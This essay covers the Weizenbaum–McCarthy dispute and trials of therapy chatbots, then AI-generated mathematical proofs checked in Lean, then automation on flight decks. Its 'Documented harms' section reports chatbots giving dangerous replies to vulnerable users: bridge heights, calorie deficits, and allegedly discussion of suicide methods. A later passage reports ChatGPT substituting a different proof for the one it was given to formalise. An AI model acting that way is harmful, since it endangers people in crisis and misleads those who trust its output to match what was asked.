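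Weizenbaum's answer, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), starts from a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding, in his sense, means working out an answer by rules, as a chess program does, while choosing means exercising judgement about what matters. A therapist who notices that a patient has changed the subject from her father can press her or let it go. A rule could select either response, but in Weizenbaum's view the choice also depends on what the therapist cares about and is prepared to answer for.

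He next argued that some judgements draw on having lived a human life, with a body, a childhood and parents. He described how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children without speaking, each knowing what the other felt. A computer has no such history. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns.

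From this he concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that wiser machines might be given such tasks later. But he rejected Colby's proposal without that qualification, calling it obscene. Unlike Dreyfus, he thought people should refuse to use such a program even if it succeeded by the usual measures.

That conclusion needs a further premise, because even if a program lacks human experience, it doesn't follow that its patients do worse or that anyone wrongs them. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, supplied a moral premise from the book, that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated this way. An election rightly treats every voter as an anonymous unit. The premise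 therefore needs an account of when impersonal treatment degrades somebody, and Buchanan found that the book mostly left readers to work this out.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that a surgeon has to regard the patient as an object while cutting, but that the patient must never be led to regard himself that way. He feared that therapy by computer would have precisely this effect, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would do too much harm to the whole culture. He compared such therapy with lobotomy, which also "cures" some disorders but does harm. As Leonardo's *The Silicon Shrink* (2025) recounts, he also thought that accepting the program as good enough would turn therapists into information processors too.

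### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in his 1976 review. He held that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, but doubted that computer science, or perhaps even psychiatry, was advanced enough to do this. He also thought that vehement and vague moralising invites abuse, because somebody has to decide which research counts as obscene.

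The two men then argued about the word "cure". McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejected the claim that lobotomy cures people and then harms them. If it destroys essential parts of the personality, he argued, it does not cure them. He asked what could be immoral about trying to build a computer therapist with the precautions customary in medicine, including tests for side-effects as well as benefits.

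This is the better way to use the word, and it refutes the lobotomy comparison, which assumes the harm that Weizenbaum had to prove. McCarthy was less convincing when he argued that computers need not remain alien to human concerns, because people who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. Those people still have bodies and were raised by other people, so the example shows that a person can develop such a view without sight and hearing, but not that a computer could develop one without living a human life.

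McCarthy's test also detects only the side-effects that somebody looks for. A drug trial follows patients for weeks or months and records their symptoms. It would not normally record whether they had come to think of themselves as machines in need of adjustment, and it could not record a change in the surrounding culture. Weizenbaum had no evidence of either change and never described what evidence would have persuaded him he was wrong. Neither man had a working program to argue about. McCarthy admitted that there was no candidate he would support and thought the project premature.

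### The Therabot trial

A serious candidate, Therabot, arrived half a century later. It is a chatbot built on a language model that researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on examples of therapeutic conversation. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured symptoms by questionnaire after four weeks and again after eight.

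| Group | Average change at 8 weeks, Therabot | Average change at 8 weeks, waiting list | Published effect size (4 and 8 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.9 points | −4.2 points | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | −3.2 points | −1.1 points | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Eating-disorder risk | −10.2 points | −3.7 points | 0.63 to 0.82 |

Each group has its own questionnaire, so points in one row are not comparable with points in another. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between Therabot users and the waiting list by a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With a *d* of 0.85, a randomly chosen Therabot user would improve more than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

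The effect size depends on the choice of standard deviation. In the depression group, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Dividing the 3.7-point difference by that gives a *d* of about 0.6, which lowers the 73 times in 100 to about 67. The researchers evidently used a different measure of spread, but the benefit is worth having either way.

One weakness of the waiting-list comparison is that participants knew whether they were getting help and rated their own symptoms. Some of the benefit could therefore come from hope, or from having something to do every day. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists the researchers' explanations: a basis in established therapies, access at any hour, and open-ended personal dialogue. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it compared Therabot as a whole with waiting.

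Many people, though, would otherwise have to wait for a therapist. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Colby had also argued for computer therapy on the grounds that therapists were scarce. Where a therapist is available, the chatbot may be the worse choice. Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders in wartime Ukraine. Anxiety scores fell by 45 to 50 per cent with a therapist and by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot.

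Even a weak control group is much better than none. Malgaroli and colleagues (2025) had no comparison group when they followed 305 adults who used another mental-health chatbot, measuring symptoms every two weeks for up to six weeks and again at ten. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better later anyway. In the Dartmouth trial, depressed participants improved by 7.9 points with Therabot, but those on the waiting list improved by more than half as much. Without the waiting list, the whole improvement would have been attributed to the chatbot.

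### Which of Weizenbaum's claims the trial can test

Weizenbaum wrote that he could not see how a computer could cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word. If relief from depression for eight weeks counts towards a cure, the trial is evidence against him. It also weakens the idea that a therapist must have lived a human life to help. A human therapist may still be necessary for some patients, such as a bereaved parent who wants to talk to somebody who has also lost a child, but an average over 106 people would not show this.

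Participants also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Supporters of the chatbot can count this as a success, since a good bond usually goes with a good outcome in ordinary therapy. Weizenbaum would have called it the ELIZA effect. The rating doesn't show which interpretation is right, because patients who feel understood give the same score whether or not the chatbot understands them.

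Weizenbaum's fear about self-image is testable, although the Dartmouth trial did not test it. Researchers could ask patients before and after treatment how far they see themselves as responsible people or as faulty mechanisms, and compare those who had a chatbot with those who had a therapist. If the two groups' answers did not differ after a year or two, his main stated reason for objecting would be weaker.

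The claim about culture is harder to test. Suppose cheap machine therapy gradually leads everyone, patients or not, to see listening to a distressed friend as a technical service. People on the waiting list live in the same society as people using the chatbot, so both groups would change together and comparing them would not reveal the change. Comparing towns or countries over many years might reveal it, but they differ in so many other ways that few sceptics on either side would accept the result.

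Effect sizes are irrelevant to the claim that machine therapy would be wrong even if it harmed nobody. Someone who holds this has to explain the wrong without appealing to harm, perhaps as deceit or a failure of respect. The charge of deceit is plausible against a program that claims to care, but much weaker against one that patients know to be a program and choose over months of waiting.

### Documented harms

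Staff monitored Therabot's conversations during the trial. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The effect sizes therefore apply to a chatbot supervised by staff, and the trial did not test what a company would be selling if it removed that supervision.

An early version of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, chose its replies from a fixed program. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, it modestly reduced their concerns about weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association later offered Tessa to the public, but withdrew it in 2023 after users reported that it was recommending calorie deficits and regular weighing. By then the company that ran it had added generative features, so the trial result, though valid, applied to a different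 program.

General-purpose chatbots have had no such trials, and many more people confide in them. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested several chatbots with a message from a user who had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some listed bridges despite the possible suicide risk. ELIZA could not have made this mistake because it had no information about bridges. A system that can give useful advice can also give dangerous advice, and its tendency to help makes it worse at detecting when it should stop.

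OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT helps or harms. If one in a thousand of these conversations goes badly wrong, that is more than a thousand every week.

Several families have sued over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the system repeatedly directed him to seek help. Chat logs can establish what the program wrote but not whether he would have lived without it, and individual cases cannot establish how common such harm is. The cases do identify a fault that developers can test for: safeguards may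 weaken over a long conversation. Tests of single replies would miss this.

### Legal limits

In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI. Its law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or issue treatment plans that they have not reviewed. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The ban has no exception for programs that do well in trials, which is consistent with Weizenbaum's position, though the legislators may not have shared his reasons.

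The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It is unclear how far the law applies to a general chatbot that makes no such claim. It could therefore stop patients from using a tested product like Therabot while leaving them free to describe the same troubles to an untested chatbot.

Other states regulate chatbots without reserving therapy for humans. Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their owners do with users' data. Disclosure prevents plain deception, but Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was typing to a program. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which addresses the documented failures more directly.

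None of these laws requires a company to run a controlled trial before release. The federal Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence for a product marketed as a treatment for a disorder. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss such products, it had not yet authorised any therapy device based on generative AI. A company that describes its chatbot as support for "wellness" can often avoid having to provide this evidence.

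## Mathematical proof by computer

In the 1970s, two mathematicians published a proof too long for anyone to check line by line, and sceptics began to question whether mathematics was the safest kind of thinking to hand to a machine. It had looked safest because a proof is either valid or invalid, and in principle anyone with the training can check it. By contrast, showing whether a therapy program helps people takes a trial of several weeks, and critics can still dispute what counts as help.

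In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, finished a proof of the four-colour theorem that used more than 1,000 hours of computer time. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map on which countries that share a border must differ in colour. (Each country has to be in one piece, and touching at a single point doesn't count as sharing a border.) Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which mathematicians accepted until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later.

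### The proof of 1976

Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem by contradiction. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. A configuration is a small group of adjoining countries with given numbers of neighbours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them, and a configuration is reducible if the smallest five-colour map cannot contain it. Appel and Haken found an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations. The smallest five-colour map would have to contain one of these configurations but cannot, so no map needs five colours.

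The easiest reducible configuration is a single country with three neighbours. Shrinking it to a point leaves a map with fewer countries than the smallest map that needs five colours, so four colours are enough. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country. Kempe correctly handled a country with four neighbours by swapping colours along chains of countries, but his argument for five neighbours contained the mistake.

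Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If each country is given a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and exactly three countries meet at every corner (counting the surrounding sea as a country), Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12, so at least one of them is positive. Nobody could repair Kempe's argument for a country with five neighbours, so Appel and Haken replaced that case with many larger configurations. They moved parts of countries' scores to neighbouring countries under fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country still has a positive score, and they showed, largely by hand, that one of their configurations always lies near it.

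Their list had nearly 2,000 configurations at first and about 1,500 in the published version. The computer checked that each was reducible by going through the colourings of the ring of countries around it and confirming that the smaller map's colouring could always be extended inwards, if necessary after swapping some colours. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only by exchanging colours throughout are counted as one.

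### Proofs too long to survey

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and see that every step follows. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-colour proof. People believed the computer's results because they had good reason to think that the machine and the program worked, much as a scientist trusts an experiment. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he concluded that anyone who accepted it had also accepted a new kind of proof, which depends partly on experience.

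Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon's proofs always hold up, so his colleagues start to take his word for results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they write "Simon says" as a step in their own papers. In Tymoczko's view, an appeal to a computer has the same form and differs only in the evidence that the source is reliable.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken had changed the method of checking without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that trusting a long hand calculation also means believing that whoever did it made no mistakes. That seems right, but it concedes much of Tymoczko's point. If every long proof depends on somebody's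 reliability, people have to ask how well it was checked. Human readers had missed Kempe's mistake for 11 years. Appel and Haken's program was written for a single purpose and few people read it, and the hundreds of pages they had worked out by hand contained errors they later had to correct.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised a plan to prove computer programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. A written derivation alone is not enough. A proof that a program is correct may be thousands of tedious lines long, they argued, so nobody will read or discuss it, and people will not come to believe it in the same way.

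The argument overestimates how reliably readers find errors, as Kempe's proof shows, and boredom doesn't affect a machine that checks proofs. But colleagues who read a proof also notice when the theorem doesn't mean what its author thinks it means, which a machine that checks only the steps will miss.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant requires a statement and a proof in a formal language, with no gaps for the reader to fill. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The user then states formally that for all *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, *m* + *n* is even. Finally, the user derives the result by showing that if *m* is *a* + *a* and *n* is *b* + *b*, then *m* + *n* is (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which fits the definition with *a* + *b* as *k*.

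Few users write out every step. They use search programs, or now language models, to fill in the details. These programs can be large and full of bugs, but they must submit any proof they find as a complete derivation to the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of logical rules. A faulty search program or language model may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, works this way. According to The Indian Express, such systems treat a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type, so checking a proof resembles checking that a program produces the right type of data.

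Someone who relies on the result no longer has to read the derivation. They still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, check that the proof adds no new axioms and has no gaps (in Lean, the keyword "sorry" marks a missing step), and read the definitions and the statement.

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with the help of Benjamin Werner, using the proof assistant Coq. He followed a simpler version of the argument, with 633 configurations, that Neil Robertson and three colleagues had published in 1997. Gonthier wrote the program that tests the configurations inside Coq and proved it correct before running it. Coq's kernel therefore checked the long calculation, the reasoning done by hand and the connection between the two.

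This removed the doubt that the special-purpose program had a bug or that the authors had made a mistake in their hundreds of pages, but it did not make the proof surveyable. Tymoczko could still object that belief in the theorem depends on a machine having run correctly. However, the machine now runs a small general program that has checked thousands of other proofs, and sceptics can run it again on different hardware.

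According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking it but could not certify the whole proof. Hales then organised a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The formal proof resolved the referees' doubt, but few other theorems could justify so much work.

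Language models have reduced the work needed to formalise proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. Hales wrote in October that such automatic translation, called autoformalisation, had become practical during the year.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that one of its unreleased models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a fluid that starts at rest, is subject only to a smooth force and has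 finite energy throughout, yet forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without bound. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

The agents had a good deal of human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built such runaway solutions by stacking infinitely many well-behaved ones, though the force in their version was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI had benefited from the work the two had done using its models. OpenAI denied having seen any of that work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products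 had helped improve its models.

Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. Quanta Magazine noted, however, that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, obtained by giving the same model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as claimed full solutions and another 27 per cent as claimed solutions of special cases. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000.

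One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Of the 719 remaining main results, 300 (about 42 per cent) had a Lean formalisation.

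Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence about the error rate, because they all came from one mistake and no expert had yet read most of the papers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the proofs that had not been formally checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. That would have delayed the others by a few weeks at most and spared many people from reading papers that might turn out to be wrong.

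Readers had a lot of work to do. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified. In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have binned it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the papers he read cited other people's work better than before.

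Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. By the company's figures, the model fully or partly solved about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. Without seeing the rest, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem it fails to solve, or how much its 372 successes depended on a good choice of problems. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

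### Yang–Mills and the November results

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released the proofs of two. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. Hundreds of computer science papers depend on it.

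OpenAI withheld the remaining proof, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks mathematicians to construct the theory rigorously and show that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the construction. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists, who, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it. In the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit reports that the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on its releases called for immediate publication.

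On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. They had compared the Lean formalisation with the problem and published its roughly one million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand it". After further complaints, they released that proof too, about a month after the original announcement.

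On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of code. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) repeats a newspaper's report that researchers had verified it. But Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article from the same week, says that the proof was still being assessed, though some members of the Lean community had complete confidence in it.

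On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a question from 1979 about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written proof checkers, which protects well against a bug in any one of them. OpenAI added nine more papers the next day, including a claim to have found the exact limit on how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied. There was no public record yet of a full review by human mathematicians.

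### Whether the theorem is true

If the kernel is sound, a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to read that statement to check whether it is the theorem people care about.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that can be simplified as follows. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and remarks that *n* + 1 is greater than *n*. The definition is a mistake, because zero counts as a natural number here and so every natural number is such a sum (5 is 5 + 0). But Lean's standard operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation makes *n* equal to 0, and Lean accepts the proof that *n* + 1 is greater than *n*. Lean would also accept a proof that *n* is 0, although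 0 is the sum of 0 and 0.

Proof checkers also miss cruder translation mistakes. If a translator writes "prime" where the author wrote "odd", the result is a valid proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the author's claim about odd numbers remains unchecked. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and reported that he could not find a single accurate one. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI systems.

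Experts are more likely to catch an error in the formal statement of a famous problem than in a formalised textbook, because the problem's official statement is short, many of them know what it should mean, and they have reason to read the formal version closely. The hundreds of lesser results from 6 October have fewer such readers. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the results were released, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

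Even a famous problem can be hard to state, as the dispute over Yang–Mills shows. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. Such a proof takes a sequence of approximations to the theory and shows that some of them converge to a limit, without revealing much about that limit. The official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of solution unless the author also establishes properties of the limit, which Woit argues OpenAI did not do. The physicists on the committee judged that the model had solved the first half of the problem, and Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, called the result a very important milestone. The Lean proof may well be faultless whoever is right, because they disagree about whether the statement it proves counts as existence of the theory.

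### Whether the published argument is the one checked

A paper and its formal proof can establish the same theorem by different arguments. Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, and his two colleagues found that this had happened with OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes. One estimate in the paper controls a solution's derivatives using four more derivatives of the function it starts from, while the closest results in the Lean code need five. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure with one quantity, while the Lean code's bound involves a further quantity, and the code proves it by a different argument.

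Their smallest example shows how such gaps arise. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have believed a false factorisation.

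Any system that keeps revising its translation of a written proof until Lean accepts it can end up with a formal proof that doesn't follow the original, because Lean checks only whether the formal proof establishes the theorem. If the written argument is invalid, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Hansen's team did not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That explanation is reasonable, but in offering it OpenAI concedes the point, since only one of the two proofs has been checked mechanically. Mathematicians who want to use the paper's four-derivative estimate in another problem will have to verify it themselves.

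The three mathematicians also argue that no program can solve the translation problem in general. A faithful translator has to recognise when a definition, such as that of *n* in the textbook, describes nothing. Some definitions have the form "the smallest *n* for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers". Deciding, for every equation of this kind, whether such an *n* exists is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. With more elaborate definitions, the difficulty increases without limit.

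The theorem rules out a translator that always gives the right verdict, but not one that requires a proof that *n* exists before translating. Such a translator would reject some sound texts, but it would not translate an empty definition. Authors should supply that proof anyway. Hansen's team accept that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to decline, and regard building one as an open problem. Meta's textbooks are more informative than the theorem about how far to trust present systems, because they contain ordinary mistakes in ordinary mathematics.

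### Whether anyone understands it

In October, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. The proof was meant to establish a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. It would spare him some technical complications, but it had not yet passed verification. Kim told the Financial Times that it was good to have the problem solved, but that he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof.

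Formal checking can establish that a result is true without helping anyone understand why. A person who read the Riemann proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish and would probably still not know why the hypothesis is true. This is another example of the opacity of scale, although here people can still check the answer.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that solving problems is a means to other ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide a journey but are not its purpose. In his view, failed attempts and partial results often teach more than the final solution. If machines reach the solution first, people may never explore the other routes or find the ideas along them. Tao concluded that further effort to improve problem-solving alone is "now actively harmful" to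 mathematics in the long term. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had started a declaration that similarly warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

The history of the four-colour theorem gives Tao some support. Kempe's proof failed, but Heawood used its method to show that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken still relied on Kempe's way of swapping colours nearly a century later. If a machine had produced a correct proof in 1879, Kempe's method and Heawood's result might both have gone undiscovered. The history also suggests that understanding doesn't reliably follow once the answer is known. Twenty years after Appel and Haken, some very able mathematicians had shortened their proof considerably, but it still needed a computer.

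Others welcomed the results. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled that it was solved. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, Kim's supervisor, worries about the power of AI companies over the field, but she called the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it draws on structures that people built.

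Knowing answers early is also useful in practice. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, the longer researchers assume it, the longer they will give up on algorithms that might exist. Readers can also use a verified proof to decide where to direct their effort. Even Woit, who calls the Yang–Mills manuscript slop in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, grants that an AI-written mathematics paper must contain something worth digging out if it comes with a Lean proof of something new and important.

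Finding the ideas in a machine's proof takes time and brings little credit, and Tao's warning is largely a prediction about whether people will still do it. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works on group theory in Edinburgh, saw OpenAI publish solutions to probably eight of the ten problems he had most hoped to see solved in his career. He could study those proofs, look for better ones or leave the subject, and after two months it is too early to know which most mathematicians in his position will choose. The November results offer an early test. Root.cz reports that many of them draw on a common framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers in several dimensions. If mathematicians learned that framework from the machine's proofs and then used it on a problem that no model had solved, they would have gained the kind of idea that Tao expects people to lose.

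## Automation on the flight deck

Airline pilots have worked with capable machines for decades, while mathematicians can only guess what years of such work will do to their skills. An autopilot holds the course and height, a flight computer follows the planned route, and the crew monitors them and stands ready to take over. Researchers have tested how well pilots monitor the machines and take over from them, and accident investigators have studied crews who failed at these tasks.

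### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as he can. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

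Operators who only watch an automated plant get no practice at controlling it. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the work is harder than usual. They then need more skill than they did before automation, but have less. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, and an emergency doesn't allow that time.

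People are bad at monitoring automated systems. An alarm can do it for them, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, no person can check those decisions as they are made. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

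She cited studies for only some of these steps. Several found that experienced operators bring a plant to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. She also relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments but overstated them, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most of them.

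Bainbridge cited no study for her claim that physical skills fade without use, and she supported the same claim about knowledge by appealing to what readers remember of their school subjects. She deduced that the operator has to step in when the work is hardest, and this reasoning holds for any system that handles the routine cases and hands over the rest.

The argument does not imply that people should go back to manual control. Bainbridge reported research in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

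### When the aid is silent or wrong

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on how people monitor instruments when a computer is monitoring them too. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

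On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it failed to respond 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. These are errors of omission. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, an error of commission. Only one student made no errors of commission, and nearly a quarter made all six.

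The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, but they still did not check it. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not explain their behaviour well.

The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first from the last:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
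|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it did not. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of the 12 did at least 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88. In a cockpit the ratio might well be higher, since the event an aid fails to recognise may be the unusual one.

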